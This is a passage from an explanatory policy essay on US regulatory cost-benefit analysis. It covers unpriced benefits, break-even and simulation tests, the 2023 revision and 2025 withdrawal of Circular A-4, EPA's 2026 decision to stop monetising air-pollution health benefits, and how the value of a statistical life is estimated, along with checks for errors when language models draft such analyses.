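The unpriced wetland, like the workers' cough in the ventilation analysis, adds nothing to the total, which is −$54 million with a VSL of $11 million. A draft that recommends against the rule because of that total has in effect priced the wetland at zero, though most people would say it is worth something.

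The agency can avoid this without inventing a price. Under Executive Order 12866, it must decide whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, and it may weigh benefits it can't quantify. The official could write that the priced benefits fall $54 million short, or about $5.45 for each of the ten million households, and that she thinks the wetland is worth at least that much to them, for stated reasons. Readers can then dispute whether it is worth $5.45 per household. If she writes only that the wetland is "important", she may be giving it whatever value makes the rule pass. As The Regulatory Review points out, regulators can treat an effect described in words as either insignificant or decisive.

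In two recent cases, the EPA did not quantify the health benefits lost under weaker regulation, which in effect valued them at zero and made the weaker regulation look better. According to Issues in Science and Technology (2026), the agency proposed to relax controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen. It estimated the industry's savings but declined to quantify the health benefits that people would lose. It also did not estimate the reduction in health benefits when it issued standards for waste incinerators that were weaker than those it had proposed in 2024.

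Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* reports that the EPA held back some health estimates, citing uncertainty about how health risks rise with exposure, its air quality models and the value of preventing an early death. The agency wants peer review of its approach before it estimates these effects again, even for informational purposes. The doubts are real, but they call for a wide range of estimates, and zero lies at or beyond the edge of any plausible range for a pollutant that causes cancer. Cato Institute similarly concludes that not quantifying health effects makes them less prominent when people evaluate the policy.

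In fiscal 2023, agencies gave a dollar figure for only costs or only benefits in 11 of 30 major non-transfer rules, which is the 36.7 percent that The Regulatory Review reported. The counts come from the *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) by OMB, the White House budget office. Agencies put both costs and benefits in dollars for 19 rules, only costs for ten and only benefits for one. They may have counted the missing effect in other units, such as illnesses or hours, for some of the 11, since OMB sorted the rules by whether the agency used money.

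Even the corrected figure may be too low. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025), which uses the draft of the same report, identifies six more rules with neither a cost nor a benefit estimate. It isn't clear whether these were transfer rules, which the count of 30 excludes. If none were, 17 of 36 rules (47 percent) lacked at least one of the two estimates.

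Earlier years were worse. Crews (2026) compiled the budget office's counts back to fiscal 2020 in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. In fiscal 2020, 66 of the 75 major rules outside the budget category lacked one or both figures, compared with 19 of 33 in 2022. Agencies issued many rules in a hurry during the pandemic, so its end may explain part of the improvement. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 32 COVID-related rules in fiscal 2020 and two in 2023. As of April 2026, the budget office had released no report for 2024 or 2025, so its counts can't yet show whether the trend has continued.

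Analyses omit benefits much more often than costs. Ten of the 11 incomplete rules in 2023 reported costs but no benefits. The Regulatory Review also cites a study of impact analyses for education rules, in which 71 percent gave dollar values for costs and 4 percent gave them for benefits. A model that learns from past analyses, or copies their format, will probably reproduce this gap by pricing the compliance hours and describing the benefits to students without valuing them.

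### Three ways to test the result

Break-even analysis asks how large an uncertain value would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. In the wetland example, V is the VSL and W is the wetland's total value, both in millions of dollars. At a 3 percent discount rate, the rule breaks even when

30V ÷ 1.344 + W = 300

which gives

V = (300 − W) × 1.344 ÷ 30

The break-even VSL is about $13.4 million with W at 0 and about $10.8 million with W at 60. The agency can use these figures without settling on an exact VSL. If every VSL it could defend lies between $11 million and $13 million, the rule passes when the wetland is valued at $6 per household and fails when it is valued at zero. The agency should then spend its remaining time on the wetland's value.

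The method also helps when the uncertain quantity is a fact. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration required food facilities to adopt controls against contamination, although it could not predict how many outbreaks this would prevent. The Regulatory Review praises the agency for calculating how effective the rule would have to be to justify its costs. In the wetland example, with a VSL of $13.7 million and no price on the wetland, the rule has to prevent about 29.4 deaths. The draft predicts 30, so an overestimate of one death would reverse its conclusion.

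A break-even value shows how large a valuation must be for the rule's benefits to cover its costs, but gives no evidence that the valuation should be that large. Someone still has to judge whether $10.8 million is a reasonable VSL. The break-even value also depends on every other number in the analysis. Each extra dollar per household for the wetland lowers the break-even VSL by about $450,000. If the wetland is left out, a 7 percent discount rate raises the break-even VSL to $19.7 million. An agency that publishes one break-even value has therefore chosen all the other valuations, perhaps without telling the reader.

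One-at-a-time sensitivity tests change a single entry, as in the last column of the inventory. They show quickly which entries matter, but they miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose the agency starts from a VSL of $13.7 million, a 3 percent discount rate and $6 per household for the wetland, which gives net benefits of +$66 million. Cutting the VSL to $11 million reduces net benefits to +$6 million, and so does restoring the VSL and dropping the wetland value. An analyst who ran only those two tests could report that net benefits stay positive in both, but if both changes are right, net benefits are -$54 million.

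Joint simulation, often called Monte Carlo simulation, tests combinations of values by varying several at once. The economist gives each uncertain value a range and a probability for each part of that range. A program draws one value for each at random, calculates net benefits, and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose the VSL is equally likely to lie anywhere from $9 million to $15 million, and the wetland's value anywhere from $0 to $12 per household. At a 3 percent discount rate, net benefits average about $28 million and are positive in about 69 percent of the draws.

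The 69 percent figure assumes that the two values are unrelated. They may be related, because richer people can pay more for both safety and wetlands. If the two values rise and fall exactly together, the average stays the same but only 61 percent of the draws are positive. OMB gives a related warning that low benefits need not go with low costs in its yearly totals. In 2001 dollars, those totals range from $30.7 billion to $49.0 billion for benefits and from $9.6 billion to $11.9 billion for costs. Subtracting low costs from low benefits and high costs from high benefits suggests net benefits of $21.1 billion to $37.1 billion, but the possible range is $18.8 billion to $39.4 billion.

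The discount rate is best kept out of the random draws because it is partly a policy choice and official guidance limits which rates an agency may use. Running the simulation separately at each rate gives positive results in about 83 percent of draws at 2 percent, 69 percent at 3 percent and 11 percent at 7 percent. If the program also drew the rate at random, the official would see a single probability somewhere between these and might not notice how much the result depended on the rate.

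A simulation also can't vary a value that isn't in it. If the program leaves out the wetland, the share of positive draws at 3 percent falls from 69 percent to 26 percent, but the output looks just as thorough because it still has thousands of trials and a smooth curve. The ranges are judgements as well. A model asked to write the simulation will supply a range for the VSL, and the economist should enter both ends of it in the inventory. Circular A-4 requires this kind of formal analysis only for much larger rules, but for a rule this size it takes a few minutes and is worth doing once the inventory exists.

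### Errors that point to a model

People also make most of the mistakes below, but the way models produce text makes some of them more likely and harder to see. No one has published a count of how often they occur in impact analyses.

Mixed dollar years show up in the inventory as different years in the same column, or as blanks. Suppose the $11 million VSL came from a study in older dollars and prices have risen by about 25 percent since, making it $13.7 million in today's dollars. A model that copies the $11 million without converting it turns a gain of $6 million into a loss of $54 million. The draft's margin is so thin that using a VSL one year out of date would wipe it out after a year of 2 percent inflation. When an agency doesn't make its dollar year clear, OMB assumes the year before the rule became final, and says this makes a negligible difference to the government-wide totals.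 But for a single rule near break-even, the economist has to find out the actual dollar year.

Official documents make this error easy. OMB gives the 2023 totals in 2001 dollars in its main text and in 2022 dollars in a footnote. The footnote puts benefits at $49 billion to $78 billion and costs at $15 billion to $19 billion, so the lowest possible net benefit is $30 billion in 2022 dollars. Subtracting the footnote's high cost estimate from the main text's low benefit estimate gives $11.7 billion, even though both numbers have a genuine source.

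If the economist can't trace a citation, the source column stays empty. Sometimes the study doesn't exist. The harder cases are studies that exist but don't contain the number, or that give two different ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives the number of major rules that the budget office reviewed in fiscal 2020 as 108 in its text and 208 in its table, and Crews gives 110. A model could return any of these figures with a citation that leads to a real page. The economist should therefore record the page or table where she found the figure, and check the original source when a commentary summarises someone else's data.

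Blended values are harder to catch because they look moderate. If one guidance document recommends a VSL of $11 million and another recommends $13.7 million, a model may write $12.35 million, the midpoint, which appears in neither. With that value, the wetland rule has a net loss of $24 million at a 3 percent discount rate when the wetland's own value is left out. A blend can also combine genuine values that don't belong together, such as a VSL from one agency, a growth rate for it from another, and a discount rate from the withdrawn version of Circular A-4. Each value passes a check against its own source. The economist can catch the mixture by asking, for each group of related entries, whether any single document recommends them all. An agency may have good reasons to combine sources, but a person should have chosen the combination and be able to explain it.

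The agency can find figures that change between runs by giving the model the same request ten times, building the inventory for each draft, and comparing the lists. A VSL that is $13.7 million in six drafts and $11 million in four has no settled source, and the agency should replace it with a value it has chosen. The comparison should include effects without prices, since the model may put a dollar value on the wetland in some drafts, only describe it in others, and omit it from the rest.

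Using the spread of those ten answers as the range in a simulation would be a mistake, because it reflects the wording of the request, the model's training text and chance. It is not evidence of what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

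## Choosing discount rates and scope under a changing Circular A-4

OMB, rather than the agency's economist, chooses some entries in the inventory. In Circular A-4, it sets the discount rates and the rules on whose gains and losses to count. It rewrote these parts in 2023 and restored the older text in 2025. Language models' training data includes both versions and twenty years of agency analyses written under the older one, so a model can produce several different answers that each have official support.

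### From one rate to two

In 1996 a group of officials led by OIRA and the President's Council of Economic Advisers wrote a best-practice guide to regulatory analysis. They took their discount rate, 7 percent a year after inflation, from Circular A-94, OMB's guidance on federal spending programmes. This was an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. A company that spends money on compliance can't invest it, so on this view a rule should return at least as much as the investment it displaces. OMB turned the guide into formal guidelines in 2000 and added a standard format for reporting costs and benefits.

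Circular A-4 replaced both documents in September 2003. OMB kept 7 percent and asked for a second set of results at 3 percent, roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous thirty years. Someone who buys such a bond gives up $100 of spending today for $103 a year later. Economists call the equivalent rate for a whole society the social rate of time preference. The 3 percent rate is better when a rule's costs reach consumers as higher prices, and 7 percent is better when they reduce investment. Analysts seldom know how the costs divide between the two, so OMB wanted results at both rates.

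Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on effects on U.S. citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. They describe who gains and who loses, but a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. For rules that affect later generations, an agency may also report results at a lower, positive discount rate.

When the two main rates lead to opposite conclusions, as they do for the wetland rule, the official has to decide which conclusion to accept.

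### The case for 2 percent

OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and the final text that November. The draft set the default discount rate at 1.7 percent, which is how much ten-year Treasury bonds paid above consumer price inflation, on average, from 1993 to 2022, according to OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The final version adjusted for a different inflation index, which added 0.3 percentage points and raised the rate to 2.0 percent. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*, Viscusi (2023), one of the nine peer reviewers, calls this the only consequential change from the draft.

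OMB also dropped the 7 percent rate. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell repeats the official explanation, "advances in the economics literature", but the circular explains the change more fully. Private capital earns more than government bonds partly because of taxes, risk and market power. OMB's preferred method accounts for this by counting a dollar of displaced investment as somewhat more than a dollar of consumption, then discounting everything at the same low rate. The multiplier on displaced investment is called the shadow price of capital, and OMB suggested trying values from 1.0 to 1.2.

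In OMB's example, a rule costs $100 million in the first year and brings $50 million in benefits in each of five years. At 2 percent, with a multiplier of 1.0, net benefits are $137.6 million. If all the costs and none of the benefits fall on investment, a multiplier of 1.2 lowers net benefits to $118.0 million. The old 7 percent rate gives a similar result, about $111.6 million. The two methods give very different results when benefits are far off. A benefit of $100 million fifty years from now is worth $37 million today at 2 percent and $3.4 million at 7 percent. The multiplier can raise the rule's costs by a fifth, while the 7 percent rate cuts the benefit to less than a tenth of its value at 2 percent.

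In an appendix issued with the circular, OMB (2023) keeps the rate at 2.0 percent until 2079 and then lowers it in steps to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. The rate declines because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. A dollar in a hundred years is then worth either 37 cents or 5 cents today, for an average of 21 cents. The constant rate that gives 21 cents is 1.57 percent, lower than the 2 percent average of the two rates. Over two hundred years the equivalent rate falls to 1.34 percent, because almost all the remaining value comes from the case with the low rate. OMB did a more elaborate version of this calculation with 100,000 simulated paths.

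Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023) supported the change, citing the long decline in real interest rates and the ethical questions that arise when an analysis affects future generations. The peer reviewers were more critical. Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, collects their comments on the draft and argues that OMB ignored a near-consensus. Several reviewers thought nobody could know the rate precisely enough to specify 1.7 percent. Christina Romer, an economist at Berkeley, pointed out that expansionary monetary policy had held bond yields down for much of the previous 15 years. Blomquist, one of the nine reviewers, objected that many people face much higher interest rates than the government does.

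Blomquist reads the reviews as supporting a central rate of about 3 percent, which is a generous reading. He and three others (Cordes, Farrow and Pizer) suggested roughly 3 percent or more, but Viscusi and Kenneth Gillingham of Yale preferred 2 percent and Romer a range of 2 to 3 percent. Joseph Aldy of Harvard found a reduction reasonable, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, wanted to keep 3 percent as one rate among several. The reviewers agreed much more strongly on the need to show results at more than one rate, and on that point OMB did go against them by setting a single default.

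The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* objects more fundamentally that the social discount rate reflects "a normative policy choice made by the analyst". This is true of part of the rate. Bond yields are data, but using them to decide how much a death in 2100 matters today is a value judgement, and so is choosing the 7 percent rate that the institute's allies in government brought back.

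### Weights for income

An extra $100 usually matters more to someone living on $20,000 a year than to someone living on $200,000. The 2023 text let agencies allow for this by multiplying each income group's net benefits by a weight:

w = (y ÷ m)^(−1.4)

Here y is the group's median income and m is the national median income. The exponent, 1.4, is OMB's estimate of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If the national median is $80,000, a group with a median income of $40,000 gets a weight of 2.64, and a group with a median income of $160,000 gets 0.38.

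Suppose a rule costs the richer group $100 million and brings the poorer group $50 million. Without weights, the rule has a net cost of $50 million. With weights, the gain counts as $132 million and the loss as $38 million, so the rule passes with a net benefit of $94 million. It would still pass if the poorer group received only $15 million. Transferring the $100 million in cash would help the poorer group far more, but a regulator usually has no power to do that.

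OMB defended the weights by arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already uses them, since it counts every dollar equally whoever gets it. Most of the reviewers accepted weights as an extra calculation at best. Aldy feared that a weighted total would be opaque. Cordes wanted agencies to show how costs and benefits fall on each group and leave the weighing to elected officials. Viscusi would have deleted the section. Farrow noted that the case for 1.4 rested on one long footnote. By Blomquist's count, eight of the nine reviewers wanted the conventional estimate to remain the main one, and the ninth, Romer, didn't say. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, found that OMB kept the weights but told agencies not to present a weighted estimate as their main result if it is less informative than the conventional one. Agencies had to publish the conventional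 estimate in either case.

The reviewers had the stronger argument because, in practice, an agency often can't say which households will bear a cost. A manufacturer may pass it to customers, workers or shareholders. Weights then multiply a guess by about seven, the ratio between the two groups in the example. Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, observes that the underlying dispute between economic efficiency and a broader measure of social welfare is much older than the 2023 revision and will outlast it.

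A model could easily misapply the weighting formula to deaths. Agencies use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor people, which already gives poorer people more weight than their own willingness to pay would. OMB therefore told agencies not to weight that value again. If a program applies the formula to every row of a spreadsheet, a prevented death valued at $10 million becomes $26.4 million in the poorer group and $3.8 million in the richer one.

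### Whose gains count

The 2023 text kept the United States as the usual focus but allowed a worldwide total as the main result in certain cases, such as when foreign effects stood in for domestic effects that are hard to estimate, or when counting them might lead other countries to reciprocate. Legal obligations could also justify it. An agency that counted benefits to foreigners also had to count costs to them, and normally had to publish a separate domestic estimate. OMB made an exception for cases where nobody could reasonably separate domestic from foreign effects, and had already decided in 2021 that greenhouse gases were such a case.

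The choice between global and domestic scope can outweigh everything else in an analysis. If a rule costs $300 million and prevents $2 billion of climate damage, $200 million of it in the United States, it has a net benefit of $1.7 billion when the agency counts benefits worldwide and a net cost of $100 million when it counts only domestic ones.

Viscusi argued that American policy should reflect the preferences of American citizens, with global benefits reported alongside. Gillingham thought a simple domestic figure would be misleading because it leaves out Americans abroad and the possibility that other countries will cut their own emissions in response. Cordes took a middle position, proposing to ask what Americans would pay to help people elsewhere and to treat the full global figure as an upper limit.

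How other countries respond is a factual question, so an agency that relies on their response should provide evidence for it. Aldy made a similar suggestion, that agencies explain how they would tell other governments they are counting effects abroad. Elected officials should decide whether a flood in Bangladesh should matter to an American regulator for its own sake. That decision shouldn't depend on which column of a climate table a model happens to use.

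### The return to the 2003 text

The revision of Circular A-4 took effect for newly proposed rules on March 1, 2024, and for other final rules on January 1, 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025, and OMB reinstated the 2003 circular in February. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still favours an update, with caveats.

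On October 21, 2025, OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, signed a memorandum that changed the treatment of repeals without amending the circular. OIRA now aims to review most deregulatory actions within 28 days, or within 14 days if the agency considers the existing rule plainly unlawful. The usual limit is 90 days (Epstein Becker Green, *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation Implications for Health Care*). Clark's stated reason was the "ossification of the regulatory process", meaning that procedure has become heavy enough to slow the President's agenda (quoted in The Regulatory Review, *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025).

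The memorandum also lists benefits that agencies may claim for a repeal without quantifying them. Sidley's *OMB’s Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* summarises them as more private and commercial freedom, gains that build up across sectors, correction of earlier overestimates of benefits and costs, and enforcement priorities that match available resources.

Stawasz notes in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that repealing a rule normally turns its benefits into costs and its costs into benefits. If consumers can buy more goods, or the same goods for less, an ordinary analysis already counts that gain. Adding a separate benefit for "liberty" counts it again, which the 2003 circular warns against. He also notes that if the liberty benefit were unique to deregulation, agencies could create it by adopting rules in order to repeal them. Deregulation can also concentrate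 harms such as dirty air and unsafe work in one neighbourhood, just as it can concentrate gains in one industry.

OIRA's point about uncertainty is reasonable because agencies estimate a rule's effects before it exists and can get them wrong. But Stawasz answers that some agencies have overestimated costs, so the estimates may be too high or too low. The obvious remedy is to measure the rule's actual effects before repealing it.

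Some people may value freedom from a rule at more than the rule costs them. An agency that believes this can calculate the break-even value of that extra benefit. If a repeal saves companies $100 million but the public loses $160 million in health benefits, the extra benefit must be worth at least $60 million for the repeal to break even. A model can write a persuasive argument about liberty that omits this figure.

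Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, is more worried about the institution. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, he argues that a deadline of 14 or 28 days leaves OIRA almost no time to comment on a repeal's legal or economic effects, and that the memorandum "effectively instructs OIRA to turn a blind eye" to analysis that shows a repeal to be costly. He concedes that earlier presidents also overrode their economists, but says they tried to respect the principle that analysis improves rules. He expects a future president who favours regulation to see little reason to demand careful analysis of strict new rules either. The one-sided deadline supports his prediction. If heavy procedure delays good decisions, it presumably delays good new rules as well as good repeals.

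### EPA stops pricing the health effects of air pollution

On January 12, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued final limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. In the most important recent change to a valuation, the agency announced in the accompanying analysis that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across). Nitrogen oxides help to form both. The agency would still estimate the tonnes emitted.

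The EPA explained that past practice "often provided the public with false precision and confidence", according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million when it proposed the turbine rule in 2024, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule includes no such estimate.

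Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answer the agency's arguments one by one in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, written for the research institute Resources for the Future. Hubbell led the EPA team that built BenMAP, the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work.

The agency had argued that its earlier analyses didn't describe the uncertainty properly. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that BenMAP routinely produces a range for each health effect and for its dollar value. After the National Academies asked in 2002 for a better account of uncertainty, the agency interviewed experts about the link between fine particles and death and used their answers in dozens of later analyses. Where two major studies gave different death rates, it published both results and warned readers not to average them.

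EPA also objected that single best estimates led the public to overestimate how well the agency understood the effects. Its own 2024 guidelines recommend giving a best estimate together with a range. Hubbell and Krupnick add that the agency applied its new standard to benefits but not to costs. It published dollar figures for the turbine rule's costs, spent six lines on their uncertainty, and said the costs might be too high. This is the strongest point in their reply because anyone can check it against the document without having to trust BenMAP.

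A third argument was that the agency lacked the confidence to put a dollar value on the effects, for example by using the value of a statistical life. Hubbell and Krupnick point to decades of research and review behind that value, which the next section examines.

The agency also doubted that cleaner air brings benefits where pollution already meets the national standard, which has been 9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre since 2024. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the standard reflects a policy judgement about an adequate margin of safety, and that studies have found no level below which the risk of death disappears. They accept that there is less evidence below about 8 micrograms. Past analyses showed how much of the benefit came from places above the standard and how much from places below it, so a sceptical reader could subtract the doubtful part.

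EPA objected to counting reductions in fine particles and ozone as benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants. The 2003 circular, now in force, tells agencies to consider important side effects, both good and bad. EPA followed that principle in 2010, when it counted the extra carbon dioxide from powering pollution controls at cement plants against the rule that required them.

EPA's complaint about false confidence has some basis in how the agency presented its results. In its press release for the 2024 particle standard, EPA promised "up to" 4,500 fewer early deaths, "up to" $46 billion in net benefits and "as much as" $77 in benefits for each dollar spent, and most readers will have remembered the high figures. Giving a range with a lower end would have corrected that impression while keeping the benefit in the total.

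In March 2026 environmental groups and the oil and gas industry each asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the turbine rule (Bloomberg Law, *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. On June 26 the same court refused to undo the 2024 particle standard (King, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, 2026). The standard therefore stays at 9 micrograms, though that doesn't decide whether benefits below it count. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, put the air-quality benefits lost through recent and proposed repeals of car and power-plant standards at about $780 billion. An outside group can thus still put a dollar value on benefits the agency leaves out, but the agency doesn't have to include that value in its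 total.

It is unclear whether any rule dictates how EPA must consider costs and benefits. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider both but that no enforceable requirement specifies how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

### Naming the version and fixing the numbers

A model that drafts an air rule today may include a dollar benefit for each tonne of particles, because agencies did so for decades, or leave it out, because the analyst attached the turbine rule as a template. Discount rates have the same problem, and asking for "the current Circular A-4" is a weak safeguard. The 2023 appendix states that it is valid until a new one appears in 2026, and nothing on the page shows that OMB has withdrawn it. The two circulars have had the same file name on the White House website, and the 2003 text is in the folder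 with the later date.

In March, OMB (2026) published newer discount rates for Circular A-94 but stated that they "do not apply to regulatory analysis". A model that searches for "OMB discount rates 2026" will probably find them first. When Robinson (2025) compared the two circulars in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, OMB had withdrawn the 2023 version of A-4 but not the similar 2023 version of A-94.

The agency therefore has to give the model the text itself, identified by date, and tell it which document prevails when two conflict. For example, the October memorandum invites agencies to claim private freedom as a benefit, while the circular warns against double counting. A reviewer can look for signs that the model used the wrong version.

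| Subject | 2003 text, in force | 2023 text, withdrawn | Warning sign in a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main discount rate | 3 and 7 percent | 2 percent | A factor of 0.8203 for year 10 |
| Distant future | Lower positive rate as an extra | 2.0 percent, falling to 1.1 | Rates that drop after 2079 |
| Income weights | No formula; describe effects by group | Optional, with exponent 1.4 | "Weighted net benefits" |
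| Foreign effects | Separate from the main result | In the main result in some cases | A worldwide total in the summary |

A dollar in year 10 is worth 0.8203 dollars today at a 2 percent discount rate. That factor should be 0.7441 at 3 percent or 0.5083 at 7 percent.

The model may not follow its instructions in every table, so the numbers should come from a parameter file, a short table that the analysis code reads each time it runs. Each line copies the value, unit, source and responsible official from the inventory, and adds the source's date and the period in which the value applies. The model can read the file but can't change it.

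Dates matter because Circular A-4 can change before a proposed rule becomes final. An agency that proposed a rule in June 2024 had to discount at 2 percent, but if it issues the final rule now, it needs results at 3 and 7 percent. A model that updates the old analysis may change the main table and leave 2 percent in an appendix. Romer advises publishing the undiscounted amounts for each year, which lets anyone apply the new rates without rebuilding the analysis.

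The economist can test whether the code uses the file by making a copy, changing the 3 percent to an odd value such as 4.13 percent, and rerunning everything. If a discounted total stays the same, someone or the model typed its rate in directly. She then needs to search the prose, because a sentence in the summary may have come straight from the model.

But she shouldn't replace every rate she finds. An analyst may need a private rate to predict what people will do. For example, a buyer who pays 20 percent on a credit card may use that rate to decide whether a more efficient refrigerator is worth buying. The analyst then uses the official rate to value the results. The file needs separate entries for the two rates, because a check that forced both to 3 percent would cause the analysis to overestimate sales of efficient refrigerators.

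### One file for every agency

OMB could go further and require all agencies to use the same file. This would prevent agencies from discounting the same kind of benefit differently because their models had used different documents, and readers could compare rules more easily. Changes to the file would also be easy to see, since each would appear as one altered line with a name and a date. By contrast, EPA's reasons for dropping health benefits appeared around page 34 of an economic analysis of turbines, where few people outside the field would have looked.

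The same design would make political changes faster. The 2023 revision took seven months from draft to final text. Nine outside experts reviewed the draft, and OMB received 4,492 comments, although Robinson cites a count of only 185 distinct, substantive ones. The reversal took a few weeks, but agencies still had to change their analyses one at a time, and economists in each could object or ask for an exception. With a shared file, an official could blank the entry for fine particles and remove that benefit from every air rule in preparation the same day.

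Some rules also don't fit a common template. In an essay excerpted by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis OIRA requires gives little useful guidance for many tax and transfer rules. Robinson points to a sentence in both versions of the circular: "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula." She also reports that agencies often ignore the guidance they already have because they lack data, time or training, or fear what an analysis would show. Fixing the discount rate in a file would not make an agency collect missing data, such as data on asthma.

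Elected officials are entitled to change a discount rate, and if the shared file made this difficult, they would only do it somewhere less visible. A better safeguard is to limit what the file contains and slow down changes to it. OMB could supply the few values that should be the same everywhere, chiefly the discount rates, and leave the rest to each agency's own file. It could publish its reasons before a change takes effect, and agencies could report results under both the old and new values for a year afterwards. Producing the second set of results from the file would take minutes. Neither OMB nor an agency should be able to use the file to remove an effect from an analysis. An official who thinks the evidence on fine particles is too weak can instead widen the range of estimates for that effect and sign the entry.

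## Checking the value placed on preventing a death

OMB sets the discount rates for every agency, but each department publishes its own value of a statistical life (VSL). A reviewer who finds $13.7 million in a model's draft needs to know what that number measures, which studies it is based on, and whether it is the right figure for the agency and year.

### What $13.7 million means

Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year from something in the water, and each would pay up to $1,370 to eliminate that risk. If nothing is done, on average one of them will die from it this year.

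VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,370 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13.7 million

The 10,000 payments of $1,370 also add up to $13.7 million, which is what the group would pay to have one fewer death among them.

The calculation only works for small risks. Someone who would pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk probably couldn't pay $6.85 million to remove a 50 percent risk, and might not accept certain death for any sum. According to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's rules typically change a person's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 at most. EPA proposed in 2010 to call the figure the "value of mortality risk reduction" and to state it per one-in-a-million risk, so $13.7 million would be written as $13.70. Its current guidelines still use the old name.

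### How economists estimate it

Most estimates come from wages. Economists collect data on thousands of workers and fit an equation such as

yearly pay = a + b × risk of death + c × (education, experience and other traits)

Here b is the extra pay that goes with each extra unit of risk among workers who are otherwise alike. If risk is measured in deaths per 10,000 workers a year and b is $1,370, the VSL is $13.7 million.

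The workers are never quite alike, however. A roofer also puts up with heat and loses pay when it rains. If some of his extra pay makes up for these drawbacks, the study overestimates the VSL. The study can also underestimate it, because people with good prospects tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid. Some workers don't know the risk they run, or have no safer job to choose, so their wages are a poor measure of what they would pay for safety.

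Publication bias adds to the problem. Suppose five studies produce estimates of −$4 million, $1 million, $5 million, $9 million and $14 million, which average $5 million. If nobody publishes the negative one, because it looks like a mistake, the published average rises to $7.25 million. In *Horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis* (2026), a statistician makes the related complaint that researchers adjust for too few differences between workers, fit many regressions, and stop when the answer has the right sign and a reasonable size.

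Researchers can use surveys to ask about the specific risk a rule addresses, and can include retired people, whom wage studies leave out. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and few people have an intuitive sense of very small probabilities. If respondents offer $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and also $500 to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000, the first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second implies $1 million.

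An official figure can hide wide variation in the estimates behind it. EPA (2024) still bases its default value on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wage studies and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, with a mean of $10.7 million. The wage estimates average $11.7 million and the survey estimates $6.2 million. Half of the 26 are below $8.6 million, so an agency that used the median instead of the mean would value each prevented death about a fifth lower. EPA warns that most of the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and that the studies may reflect obsolete preferences.

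### From scattered figures to departmental guidance

In 1983 EPA gave its analysts a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million, in 2001 dollars, for the value of preventing a death. Two economists could both follow that guidance and use values that differed by a factor of 18.

According to Gribbin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), the Transportation Department adopted a single figure of $2.5 million for preventing a death in January 1993, along with a method of adjusting it for inflation. When the department revised the value in 2008, its truck-safety agency, FMCSA, announced in *Availability of Supporting Materials* that it would use the new value in all open rulemakings. A larger overhaul in 2013 raised the figure to $9.1 million. In *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, Trottenberg and Rivkin also told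 analysts to test their results at $5.2 million and $12.9 million.

The central values now in force are as follows.

| Agency | Value | Dollar year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department | $14.2 million | 2025 | The 2013 method, updated for prices and real incomes |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026 | 2025 | A 2016 literature review, updated for prices and real incomes |
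| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates from 1974–1991, updated for prices only |

The first figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a web page the department updated in March 2026. The second comes from Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026), which also gives low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

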